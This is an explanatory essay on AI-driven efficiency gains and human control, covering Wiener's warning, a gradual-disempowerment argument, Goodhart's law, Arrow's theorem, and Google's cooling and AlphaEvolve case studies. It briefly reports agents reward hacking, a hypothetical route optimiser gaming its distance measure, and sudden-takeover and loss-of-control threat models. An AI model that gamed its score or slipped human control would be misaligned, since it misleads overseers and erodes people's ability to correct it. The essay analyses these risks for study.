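# Could AI Drive Efficiency Gains Without Human Direction, and What Would That Mean for Human Control?

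## The question and the argument behind it

A thermostat switches a heater on when a room gets colder than a set temperature and off when it gets warmer. Nobody needs to approve each switch, because an engineer wrote the rule and the person in the room picked the temperature. A large office building, with dozens of pumps, fans and chillers, is harder to run well. One program might use weather forecasts and past energy bills to work out which settings would use less electricity, then show them to an operator, who decides whether to apply them. Another might do the same calculation and then change the settings itself.

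The thermostat acts without human approval, but it only follows the engineer's rule. The advisory program may come up with settings that no engineer had thought of, but a person decides whether to apply them to the chillers. The program that changes the settings itself can come up with entirely new ones and apply them before anyone has looked at them.

Companies already use AI to schedule computers, cool buildings, route lorries and write code, and in some of these cases the software applies what it finds without a person approving each step. Efficiency rises when the same inputs produce more of a chosen output, or when fewer inputs produce the same output. How far can AI raise efficiency without people deliberately directing the gains? If such gains become common, what happens to people's control over the economy and the state?

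### Models, agents and evaluators

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or earn high scores on practice tasks. On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, with little or no approval of individual steps. Engineers usually build one by wrapping a model in ordinary software. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes a typical design in which a "scaffold" gives the model tools and manages the loop. The model writes a command, such as one to run a test on some code. The scaffold runs the command and feeds the result back as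 text, then the model writes the next command, and this repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. The same model can be used in an adviser or an agent, depending on what the surrounding software does with its text.

Optimising means searching for the option that makes some number, called the measure, as high or as low as possible. The measure might be electricity used, cost per parcel or profit. In the office building, *x* is one complete list of pump, fan and chiller settings, and *M(x)* is the electricity the building uses with those settings. The program looks for the *x* with the lowest *M(x)*, within limits that somebody has set, such as a minimum of 19 degrees in every room. Anything in neither the measure nor the limits has no weight in the search. If fan noise is missing from both, the program will look for the settings that use the least electricity within the limits,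 however loud they make the building.

An automated evaluator is a program that scores each candidate so that no person has to. It may be a simulation of the building or a meter on the real one; for code it is often a set of pass-or-fail tests. With an evaluator, a computer can propose a candidate, score it, keep it if it beats the best so far, and repeat thousands of times overnight. Evaluators also help explain why AI is much stronger in some fields than in others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new direction for research. A high score does not always mean a good solution. METR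 searches its agents' runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets the score without doing the job, and has several people review suspicious runs.

### Wiener's warning

The worry that such a loop might outrun the people who started it is much older than the present technology. Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, described it early on in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was the draughts-playing machines of his day. The simplest kind scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine also reviewed the record of past games and changed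 the weights to the ones that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people might in principle eventually understand everything such a machine does. But machines act faster than people, so that understanding, and any criticism based on it, may come long after the task is over. Similarly, a driver may see a wall and still hit it because the car reaches it before he can brake. An off switch is not enough, since somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared having the switch without that knowledge to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the position of his limbs, so he cannot stand up.

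Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machines all work, but the program maximizes bottle output when the owner wanted a solvent business. Wiener wrote that if an operation is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

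Wiener's factory owner might have survived either the wrong measure or the speed alone, but the two together ruin him. With the right measure, the speed would have made him rich. If the factory had been slow, he would have noticed the unsold bottles in time. But he loses only his own factory, and other firms go on making bottles in sensible numbers. It takes several more steps to get from one bankrupt manufacturer to a society that has lost control of its own affairs.

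### The argument in five premises

1. AI systems can find and apply efficiency gains while people make few of the decisions.
2. Systems that have permission to act gain more than systems that only advise.
3. Competition leads organisations to grant that permission, and the gains spread.
4. Once organisations have granted it widely, the permission removes what human control depends on.
5. The result is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

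The office building shows how the early steps fit together. A landlord lets the program set the chillers directly and pays less for power than a neighbouring landlord who employs an operator to approve every change. After a year or two of higher bills, the neighbour does the same. Neither has lost control of anything that matters much, because either could bring the operator back and pay the difference.

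Premise 4 concerns what happens once the same thing has occurred in purchasing, lending, hiring and tax collection. By then the people who used to judge this work may have left or forgotten how, and an organisation that wanted to go back might not be able to afford it. Human control here means people's ability to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them, and the premise is that this ability wears away. Under this hypothesis, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. Premise 5, the conclusion, adds the word "lasting". Many bad policies end because people notice the damage and reverse them, so the argument needs a reason why they could not do so this time.

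The argument does not depend on malice, superhuman intelligence or faulty programs, and every organisation involved may be acting sensibly by its own standards. Finding that each system does exactly what its owner asked would therefore not refute it.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true, which makes its probability easy to overestimate. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance. The overall risk could be higher, because people could lose influence in other ways, for instance if a government that faced no competition handed its decisions to machines. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Engineers can test premises 1 and 2 on actual systems. Premise 3 is about organisations, and it fails wherever the law or the consequences of mistakes make it not worthwhile to give AI permission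 to act. Premises 4 and 5 are about whole societies, and no society has yet run itself this way.

### Sudden takeover and deliberate misuse

Much of the public alarm about AI concerns a different scenario, a sudden takeover in which one very capable system, or a group of them, improves quickly and then overpowers people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects recent examples of this fear, including a warning from Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff. She expects that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop of self-improvement would be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". According to the article, many premises of such forecasts remain hotly contested, and even within the AI safety community most people expect the extreme risks to be years away, not months.

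Part of the new alarm comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also found that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted, so outsiders cannot check how strong the case is.

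Deliberate misuse is a separate risk, in which a person uses AI to build a weapon or attack a computer network, and the system may work exactly as designed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment (a system pursues something its makers did not want) and systemic risks, which can arise even if no single system behaves badly. The five premises describe a systemic risk. Grey and Segerie note that the categories overlap. An economy that already runs on agents would presumably be easier for a hostile system or person to seize.

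Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control in more detail. Sudden loss centres on one competent system and follows a fairly direct path to disaster. Chin compares it to the 1973 military coup in Chile. Gradual loss is unintended and comes from many systems interacting. Chin compares it to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the selling by high-speed trading programs that followed cut the value of American shares by almost $1 trillion. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading behind it had taken years. It is a good precedent for machines interacting in ways nobody planned, but a poor one for premise 5, because prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

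The remedies also differ. For a sudden takeover, Chin places most of the safeguards early, such as halting development when a model nears dangerous abilities. Early safeguards are hard to apply to a gradual loss of control, because that loss begins with capable, useful AI, which nearly everybody wants.

### How long a task agents can complete

Premise 1 depends on how much work an agent can do unaided, and at the end of 2026 the answer varies enormously with the method of measurement. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent has an even chance of success. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities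 are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential growth continued for some abilities but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites but disputes an outside extrapolation that puts the best models at 30 to 40 hours. Results from real work are far lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If the standard is success four times in five, which matters more for a system that nobody is checking, Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and can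 be scored by software, and because its human comparison is a skilled person who is new to the project. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that reanalysis barely changes the doubling time, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the work that agents hand in as complete also contains mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, so the agents often need close supervision.

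## What counts as an efficiency gain, and who decides

However long an agent can work unaided, it needs a way to tell better results from worse ones, and the physical facts of a job do not provide one. The economist Paul Heyne, writing for the online economics library Econlib, points out that every process is perfectly efficient in strictly physical terms, because output always equals input. An engineer who rates one engine above another counts the useful work and leaves out the waste heat, but what is useful depends on what somebody wants. Someone in a freezing garage may value the engine's heat more than the work it does.

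### Efficiency, productivity, profit and growth

*On efficiency and effectiveness* (2013), a staff note from the Productivity Commission, an Australian government advisory body, distinguishes several senses in which economists use "efficiency". Technical efficiency compares physical quantities, such as litres of fuel per parcel delivered. Productive efficiency also takes prices into account. A firm that saves a litre of cheap fuel by using an extra hour of expensive labour has not lowered its costs. Allocative efficiency depends on whether people value the output more than anything else the same resources could have produced. A factory may make fax machines with almost no waste and still be a poor use of resources if people would value other products more. Dynamic efficiency applies the same reasoning to investment and invention over time.

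The program that runs the chillers in an office building works on technical efficiency. It might find settings that use a fifth less electricity, but it will never find that the town has too many offices and the building should become flats, because it searches only chiller settings.

Productivity is the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs, which makes it close to technical efficiency. But a country can get richer while its productivity growth slows, as Australia did during its mining boom, an example the Productivity Commission gives. High mineral prices drew workers and capital into mining and made poorer deposits worth digging, so income rose while productivity growth fell. Keeping the workers in their old jobs would have made people worse off. Profit is revenue minus cost, so a mine's profit can double when ore prices jump, even if nobody works differently. Growth is a rise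 in total output, which a country can get by putting more people and machines to work.

### A delivery schedule with winners and losers

A hypothetical haulage firm has ten lorries, each of which delivers 100 parcels and drives 100 km in an eight-hour shift. New software cuts the route to 90 km, but the shorter route runs through the town centre, where drivers queue for loading bays, so the shift grows to eight and a half hours. These numbers are made up, but a 10% cut is realistic. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites savings of 8–10% from the route-planning software at UPS, the American parcel company.

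| Per lorry, per day | Old schedule | New schedule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 km | 90 km | −10% |
| Shift | 8 hours | 8.5 hours | +6% |
| Parcels per km | 1.00 | 1.11 | +11% |
| Parcels per driver-hour | 12.5 | 11.8 | −6% |

A program set to minimise distance would correctly adopt the new schedule, while one set to minimise working hours would correctly reject it.

Economists have two standard tests for a change that affects several people. The first is whether it is a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose each kilometre costs the firm £1 in fuel and wear, so the new schedule saves it £10 per lorry per day. The drivers earn a flat daily wage, so they work the extra half hour unpaid, and each would have wanted £8 to agree. The firm gains and the drivers lose, so the schedule fails the Pareto test.

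The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is looser. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. Here the firm could pay each driver £9, which would leave both sides £1 better off, so the schedule passes. If the firm actually pays, the change becomes a Pareto improvement. But the test requires only that the firm *could* pay, so the schedule passes even if the drivers receive nothing.

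The Kaldor-Hicks result can also depend on which schedule came first. Suppose a driver would want £12 to give up half an hour of her evening but could afford only £7 to buy it back. Moving to the new schedule fails the test because the firm's £10 does not cover her £12. Once the new schedule is in force, moving back also fails because her £7 does not cover the firm's £10. The test therefore favours whichever schedule is already in place, which gives an advantage to whoever can act first. A firm that lets software change the routes overnight and hears complaints in the morning has already made the new schedule the starting point.

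### When a saving raises total use

The new schedule reduces the distance driven per parcel, but the firm's lorries may still drive further in total. William Stanley Jevons noticed the same effect in 1865. As steam engines burned less coal for the same work, Britain burned more coal in total, because people found new uses for cheaper steam power. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), this kind of direct rebound needs both an efficiency improvement and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price falls.

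He and colleagues give the growth in activity that would cancel out an efficiency gain. If a change saves a fraction *η* per unit and activity then grows by a fraction *ε*, total use becomes (1 − *η*)(1 + *ε*) times what it was. Total use is unchanged when *ε* = *η*/(1 − *η*), which for a 10% saving is about 11%. The ten lorries drove 1,000 km a day before the change and 900 km after it. If the firm cuts its prices and wins 15% more parcels, they drive 1,035 km.

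In the same paper, He and colleagues model what full adoption of AI would do to energy use in the United States. Commercial buildings would save 0.22 quadrillion British thermal units (quads) a year, while industry would use 1.25 quads more and transport 1.12 more. The net increase is more than three times what American data centres used in 2023. However, these results depend largely on assumptions about demand. No rebound estimates specific to AI exist for these sectors, so the model relies on older research, some of it about ride-hailing and driverless cars. In the model, a sector's energy use rises if the value for the strength of its demand response exceeds roughly 0.8. He and colleagues assumed values of 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, so energy use falls there, and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so it rises in both. A more cautious reading of the older research halves the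 net increase.

*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by 20–70%, which implies that energy use per unit of work fell by 61–73%. Some of the extra workload would surely have come without these savings, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise in total energy use was caused by efficiency. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies Jevons's idea, that efficiency gains can increase total use, to cheap machine evaluation. It warns against treating the idea as a law, since the rebound depends on how demand responds and on what other costs remain.

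A rebound is not necessarily bad, because the firm's extra parcels go to people who wanted them. The new schedule would be a success to somebody counting parcels but a failure to somebody counting fuel.

### Turning many rankings into one

To settle the delivery dispute, the firm could combine everyone's interests into one score. Economists call a rule that does this for a whole society a social welfare function. A simple one adds up people's gains and losses, each multiplied by a weight. With equal weights, the schedule scores £10 for the firm minus £8 for the driver, or +£2, so the firm should keep it. But a pound may matter more to the driver than to the firm's owner. If it matters one and a half times as much, the score is £10 − 1.5 × £8 = −£2, and the firm should drop the schedule. The score turns negative when the driver's weight rises above 1.25. The software can calculate the score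 for any weight, but it can't work out from that calculation which weight to use.

Perhaps the weights are avoidable, and it is enough to ask people to rank the options. Suppose there are three possible schedules, one with the least distance, one with the shortest shifts and one with the earliest deliveries, and three parties with a vote each:

- The owner ranks least distance first, then shortest shifts, then earliest deliveries.
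- The drivers' representative ranks shortest shifts first, then earliest deliveries, then least distance.
- The customers' representative ranks earliest deliveries first, then least distance, then shortest shifts.

Two of the three prefer least distance to shortest shifts, two prefer shortest shifts to earliest deliveries, and two prefer earliest deliveries to least distance. Each schedule therefore loses to one of the others in a majority vote. If the three vote on one pair and then vote between the winner and the remaining schedule, the result depends on which pair they vote on first. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the schedules win.

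The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and in 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking and never produce a circle. He also required that the group prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, that no single person get their way on every question regardless of the others, and that the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that no rule meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options.

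There are ways round Arrow's theorem, so some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, go too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Majority voting by an odd number of people always gives a consistent ranking if everyone judges the options along a single scale, such as the length of the shift, and likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite. The middle voter's favourite wins. Another way is for people to grade the options, say as good, acceptable or terrible, and rank them by their middle grade. This meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, although it is only useful if people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow acknowledging in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover grading. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework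 to use numbers for how much each person benefits. Adding these numbers brings back the problem of weighing one person's benefit against another's, a comparison Arrow thought made no sense.

More computing power does not help with this. Arrow's proof covers every possible rule, so no AI system will find one that economists overlooked. An AI system could poll the whole town and work out the result under each method of combining the answers, but something still has to determine which method to use. The same is true when an AI system designs a tax or divides up a public budget.

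### Goodhart's law

Even a measure that everyone accepts can become unreliable. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist working on monetary policy at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. The general form of Goodhart's law is that when people pursue a measure hard enough, it stops tracking what it was meant to represent.

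To see why, suppose a plan's score is *S* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is the value people care about and *E* is everything else that affects the score. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a plan that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in *V*. Searching harder for high-scoring plans still increases *V* in this case, but on average by only half as much as it increases the score.

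The problem gets much worse if a few options have an enormous *E*. Among the routes a human dispatcher would draw, shorter ones are cheaper and serve the customers just as well. A program that tries a million plans may find one that records every remote customer as "not at home" and leaves their parcels at the depot. Distance falls by 40% and the firm starts losing customers. Nobody thought of this plan when choosing the measure, because no dispatcher would have proposed it. Wiener's bottle factory went wrong in a similar way, and so do the agents in METR's "reward hacks".

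Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and its strength depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. The haulage firm could reduce the divergence by adding a rule that every parcel must arrive by six o'clock. But people usually discover which rule was missing only after something has gone wrong, so someone has to keep checking the measure against the goal.

### Profit as a measure that nobody chose

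The owner of the haulage firm might find this academic. He can look at his profit instead of a social welfare function, and no committee chose profit as the measure for the whole economy. If AI systems simply raise profits, perhaps their gains need no human direction, even in the choice of measure.

Heyne makes a good case for this view in his Econlib article. He imagines a corner lot that could hold a gas station, a condominium, a florist or a restaurant. Everyone in town may have a different opinion, but the owner can accept the highest bid without reconciling them. Money bids can also serve purposes other than commerce. In 1934, when the law treated hawks as vermin, a group of bird lovers bought a Pennsylvania mountain where people had been shooting them and turned it into a sanctuary. Heyne argues that every concept of efficiency needs some measure of value, and that money works remarkably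 well because it combines the judgements of a huge number of strangers.

But he also says that these prices depend on people owning things privately and being fairly free to trade them, and that they reflect only the valuations of those who are willing and *able* to pay. Nobody owns the air over a city or pays to use its streets at rush hour, so drivers treat both as free, with a result that none of them wants. The Productivity Commission lists the formal conditions under which markets can be shown to be efficient, which real markets meet only roughly: full information, competition in which no firm has market power, and no side effects on people outside the deal.

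In the delivery schedule example, the new route adds £10 to the firm's profit per lorry per day if drivers earn a flat daily wage. If the law instead makes the firm pay for overtime at £24 an hour, the extra half hour costs £12 and the same route loses £2. A profit-maximising program would adopt the route under one law and reject it under the other, even with the same roads, lorries and software. The legislators who wrote the overtime rule have therefore helped to choose the route unintentionally, since they had probably never heard of route-planning software.

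The owner is therefore right that nobody had to choose profit as a measure for society as a whole. Competition may even force it on firms whose owners would rather pursue something else. But what counts as a cost and who owns what depend on many human decisions made in parliaments, courts and wage negotiations. Even an article from the free-market Mises Institute criticises economists for assuming that everybody shares the same ends, when people's ends clash and politics has to settle "whose ends shall rule".

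Letting an AI system choose the measure of efficiency does not remove human direction. A system told only to "improve the business" would have to prefer some results to others, and those preferences would come from its instructions, its training or the examples it had seen. So every efficiency gain involves some human direction in the choice of measure. But that direction may be old, spread across thousands of people and unintended in its effects, so the existence of a measure does not prove that anyone controls it.

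### The economic alignment problem

If today's economy sets the measure of efficiency, AI may inherit the economy's faults. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. In AI research, alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. O'Neill and colleagues apply the word to the economy, which they think pursues growth at the expense of human wellbeing and the environment. AI companies compete for profit and speed in this economy, so the systems they build are "unlikely to be aligned" with wellbeing and sustainability.

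The evidence supports this cautious claim better than the stronger claim that AI will serve whatever the economy already rewards. Companies tend to build what customers pay for, and customers pay for many things that are good for them, including medicines and safer cars. O'Neill and colleagues go further, warning that a superintelligent system trained on the idea of endless growth might come to treat people as resources for its own expansion. They report no experiment in which a model picked up such a goal from the economy around it, and developers train models on examples and practice tasks rather than on national income.

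Their remedy is "satisficing", or meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one quantity to the extreme. The haulage firm might accept any schedule that delivers every parcel, covers less than 95 km and keeps the shift under eight and a quarter hours. This would reduce the danger from Goodhart's law, since cutting the distance further would not improve the program's score. Someone still has to choose the measures and decide that eight and a quarter hours is short enough. O'Neill and colleagues would leave such decisions to democratic deliberation. They also want caps on resource use, taxes on environmental damage, and a preference for AI that people use as a tool over agents that decide for them.

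An economist who favours growth would probably begin with what growth has done for people. The Productivity Commission holds that a rise in productivity, all else equal, unambiguously raises the standard of living an economy can provide. Heyne points to the catastrophic failure of the twentieth-century societies that tried to do without private property and market prices. On this view, the rebound effect is mostly good. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, describes the optimistic case that cheaper AI will spread through the economy and raise everyone's productivity and welfare. It replies that unemployment and inequality could outweigh the benefit of lower prices, and that the tax could wait until AI has begun to transform growth.

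The growth economist would add that if lorries pollute, the government should tax the pollution and let firms find the cheapest way to reduce it. O'Neill and colleagues also recommend such taxes, so the two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. But unlike the growth economist, O'Neill and colleagues doubt that output can keep growing while its environmental damage shrinks, and that extra income still makes people in rich countries much better off. If they are wrong, correcting prices may be enough to make profit a tolerable measure for AI to pursue, but if they are right, AI that pursues profit would still produce more than is good for people, even in a well-taxed economy.

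## What "on its own" means, tested on real cases

An efficiency gain involves four decisions: choosing the measure, choosing the problem to work on, finding the solution, and putting it into use. In the office building, somebody has to decide to save electricity, and somebody has to look for the savings in the chillers rather than in the lights or the lifts. Then a person or a program works out better settings, and a person or a program applies them.

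A system can make one of these decisions on its own and have no part in the others. For example, the thermostat only puts a solution into use, and the advisory program only finds one. Under Premise 1, people need to make only a few of the decisions, so it matters which ones.

The split into four is only a convenience, and engineers have older ways of sorting cases. The best known comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s and ranked automation on ten levels. At level four the computer suggests an action, which the person may ignore. At level five it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level seven it does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level ten it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

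These levels describe how much say a person has over each action, which the four decisions capture only roughly. But nearly all of the levels start from a job that has already been chosen. A program that minimises a building's electricity bill and one that minimises tenants' complaints could both be at level seven, although they would run the building quite differently.

### Google's data-centre cooling

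The servers in a data centre turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry away. Evans and Gao (2016) explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that this equipment is hard to run well because its parts affect one another in complicated ways, the weather keeps changing, and no two sites are alike. Engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the site would run under different settings. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could rule out settings that would break an operating limit.

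This first system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out themselves. Energy use fell sharply when the engineers switched the recommendations on at a working data centre, and jumped back when they switched them off. Evans and Gao put the saving at 40% of the energy used for cooling.

The 40% saving on cooling is a much smaller share of the site's total electricity use. The industry's usual measure of efficiency, power usage effectiveness, is the building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, and everything above 1 is overhead. Evans and Gao equate the 40% saving with a 15% cut in overhead, because overhead also includes electrical losses. If a data centre starts at a hypothetical 1.12, cutting the overhead of 0.12 by 15% brings it to 1.102. The whole site then uses about 1.6% less energy, which is still a lot of electricity at Google's scale.

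Two years later the software was setting the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) attributes the change to operators, who had found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Every five minutes, the new system read the sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sent the best permitted combination back to the data centre. That is about 105,000 rounds of decisions a year at a single site.

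Google gave the system eight safety mechanisms. Before acting on the equipment, the software discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits that the operators had written, and the data centre's own controller then checked them against a separate set. Other software continuously monitored the plant for violations and kept the cloud and the equipment in constant contact. After a violation, control would switch automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth handover to prevent sudden changes. The ordinary rule-based controls served as a backup, and an operator could override the system at any time.

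The engineers also limited the system to a narrower operating range than they might have allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

Even within these limits, the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the extra data the system gathered as it ran. Some of what it found surprised people who had run the plant for years. Dan Fuenffinger, a data-centre operator, said it learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Operators had already learned from the advisory version to spread the load across more machines than they had been using.

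The 40% and 30% figures don't show that direct control saved less than advice, because they measure different things. The 2016 figure is the drop in total cooling energy when engineers turned the recommendations on at one site. The 2018 figure is the average drop, across several data centres, in the energy needed for each unit of cooling, compared with a historical baseline "before AI control". If operators were already following the software's advice during the baseline period, the 30% came on top of some of the earlier saving. Part of the rise from 12% over nine months may also be due to the weather rather than learning, since the period covered more than one season and Gamble and Gao do not say whether they corrected for this.

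A later experiment controlled for the weather much better. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar method at two sites outside Google, a university's chiller plant and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between their system and the usual rule-based controls, so both faced roughly the same conditions. Their system saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

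Luo and colleagues also show in detail how people and software divided the work. At each step, the software sampled 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded any it predicted would break one of 24 limits, such as a maximum temperature. Several networks then predicted the energy use of each remaining option. The software usually chose the option with the lowest *μ* + *ασ*, where *μ* is the networks' average prediction, *σ* is how far they disagree, and *α* sets how heavily that uncertainty counts against an option. Suppose one option has *μ* = 100 and *σ* = 2, while another has *μ* = 97 and *σ* = 6. With *α* = 1 they score 102 and 103, so the software takes the first, more certain option even though the second would probably use less energy. Now and then it favoured an uncertain option on purpose to collect data it could learn from, in effect running small experiments on an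 occupied building.

So the engineers chose energy as the measure and chillers as the problem, and even decided how bold the search should be. The software found and applied the settings. It is less clear how far this arrangement has spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the two sites as field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

### AlphaEvolve

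The cooling software picks numerical settings for equipment that engineers have already installed. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches a much larger space because it writes computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which software assembles a prompt and sends it to Google's Gemini language models, which write new programs. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones. An automated evaluator runs and scores each program, and a database stores the results. A selection rule then picks which programs go into the next prompts.

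Automatic scoring matters because most changes to good code make it worse. If only one candidate in a thousand beats the current best, and candidates are independent, it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of at least one improvement (1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.95). An engineer who spent ten minutes judging each would need 500 hours, while a program might score them all overnight. The real loop should do better than this estimate because each round builds on the best programs so far.

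AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, a task handled by software called Borg. By May 2025, Google had been using the rule for over a year. It recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The rule is short, readable code, so engineers can inspect it, predict what it will do and fix it. AlphaEvolve also sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

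A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported more results. In Spanner, a Google database, better rules for reorganising stored data reduced "write amplification", the amount of data written to storage relative to the original request, by 20%. A search for better ways to manage a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data, took two days, while similar work had once taken people months. Google also adopted a circuit that its chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive but efficient, and began regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips.

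These figures are Google's own, and outsiders cannot rerun its data centres to check them. The mathematical results are easier to verify. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which improved on a method from 1969, and any competent mathematician can check the steps. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems and reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%.

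*How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) gives the clearest account of what people contribute. It describes a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 storage locations, where workers on electric trucks collect cartons. FM Logistic, which runs the warehouse, wanted shorter routes. Its team gave AlphaEvolve the existing routing program as a starting point and wrote an evaluator that replayed 60 real collection tours. The evaluator rewarded a low average distance per item picked and penalised programs for overloading a truck, missing an order, assigning the same box twice, making older orders wait behind newer ones, or taking too long to calculate a route.

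Each penalty guards against Goodhart's law by correcting one mismatch between the score and what the warehouse needs to do. The team had to foresee these mismatches or notice them in the results, because the score is the search's only information about what a warehouse is for.

FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in routing efficiency and over 15,000 km less travel a year, which implies an original distance of about 145,000 km. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google, so neither is neutral. They also don't make clear whether the 10.4% comes from the 60 test tours or from actual picking in the warehouse. According to trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’*, the company says the reduction comes from actual picking after the change.

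An executive at FM Logistic said the new routes also improved working conditions. That may well be true, since the workers travel less, but none of the penalties that Klimowicz and Nawalgaria list concerns working conditions, so any improvement was a by-product.

Google DeepMind limits the method to problems whose solutions can be written as algorithms and checked by a computer. Finding shorter routes qualifies, but deciding whether FM Logistic should open a warehouse in another town does not, because the answer depends on customers and competitors over many years, and a program cannot rerun those years to test each proposal. A language model could grade proposals that ordinary software cannot, but somebody would still have to tell it what makes a proposal good, and the search would then favour the proposals it scored highly, whether or not they were good.

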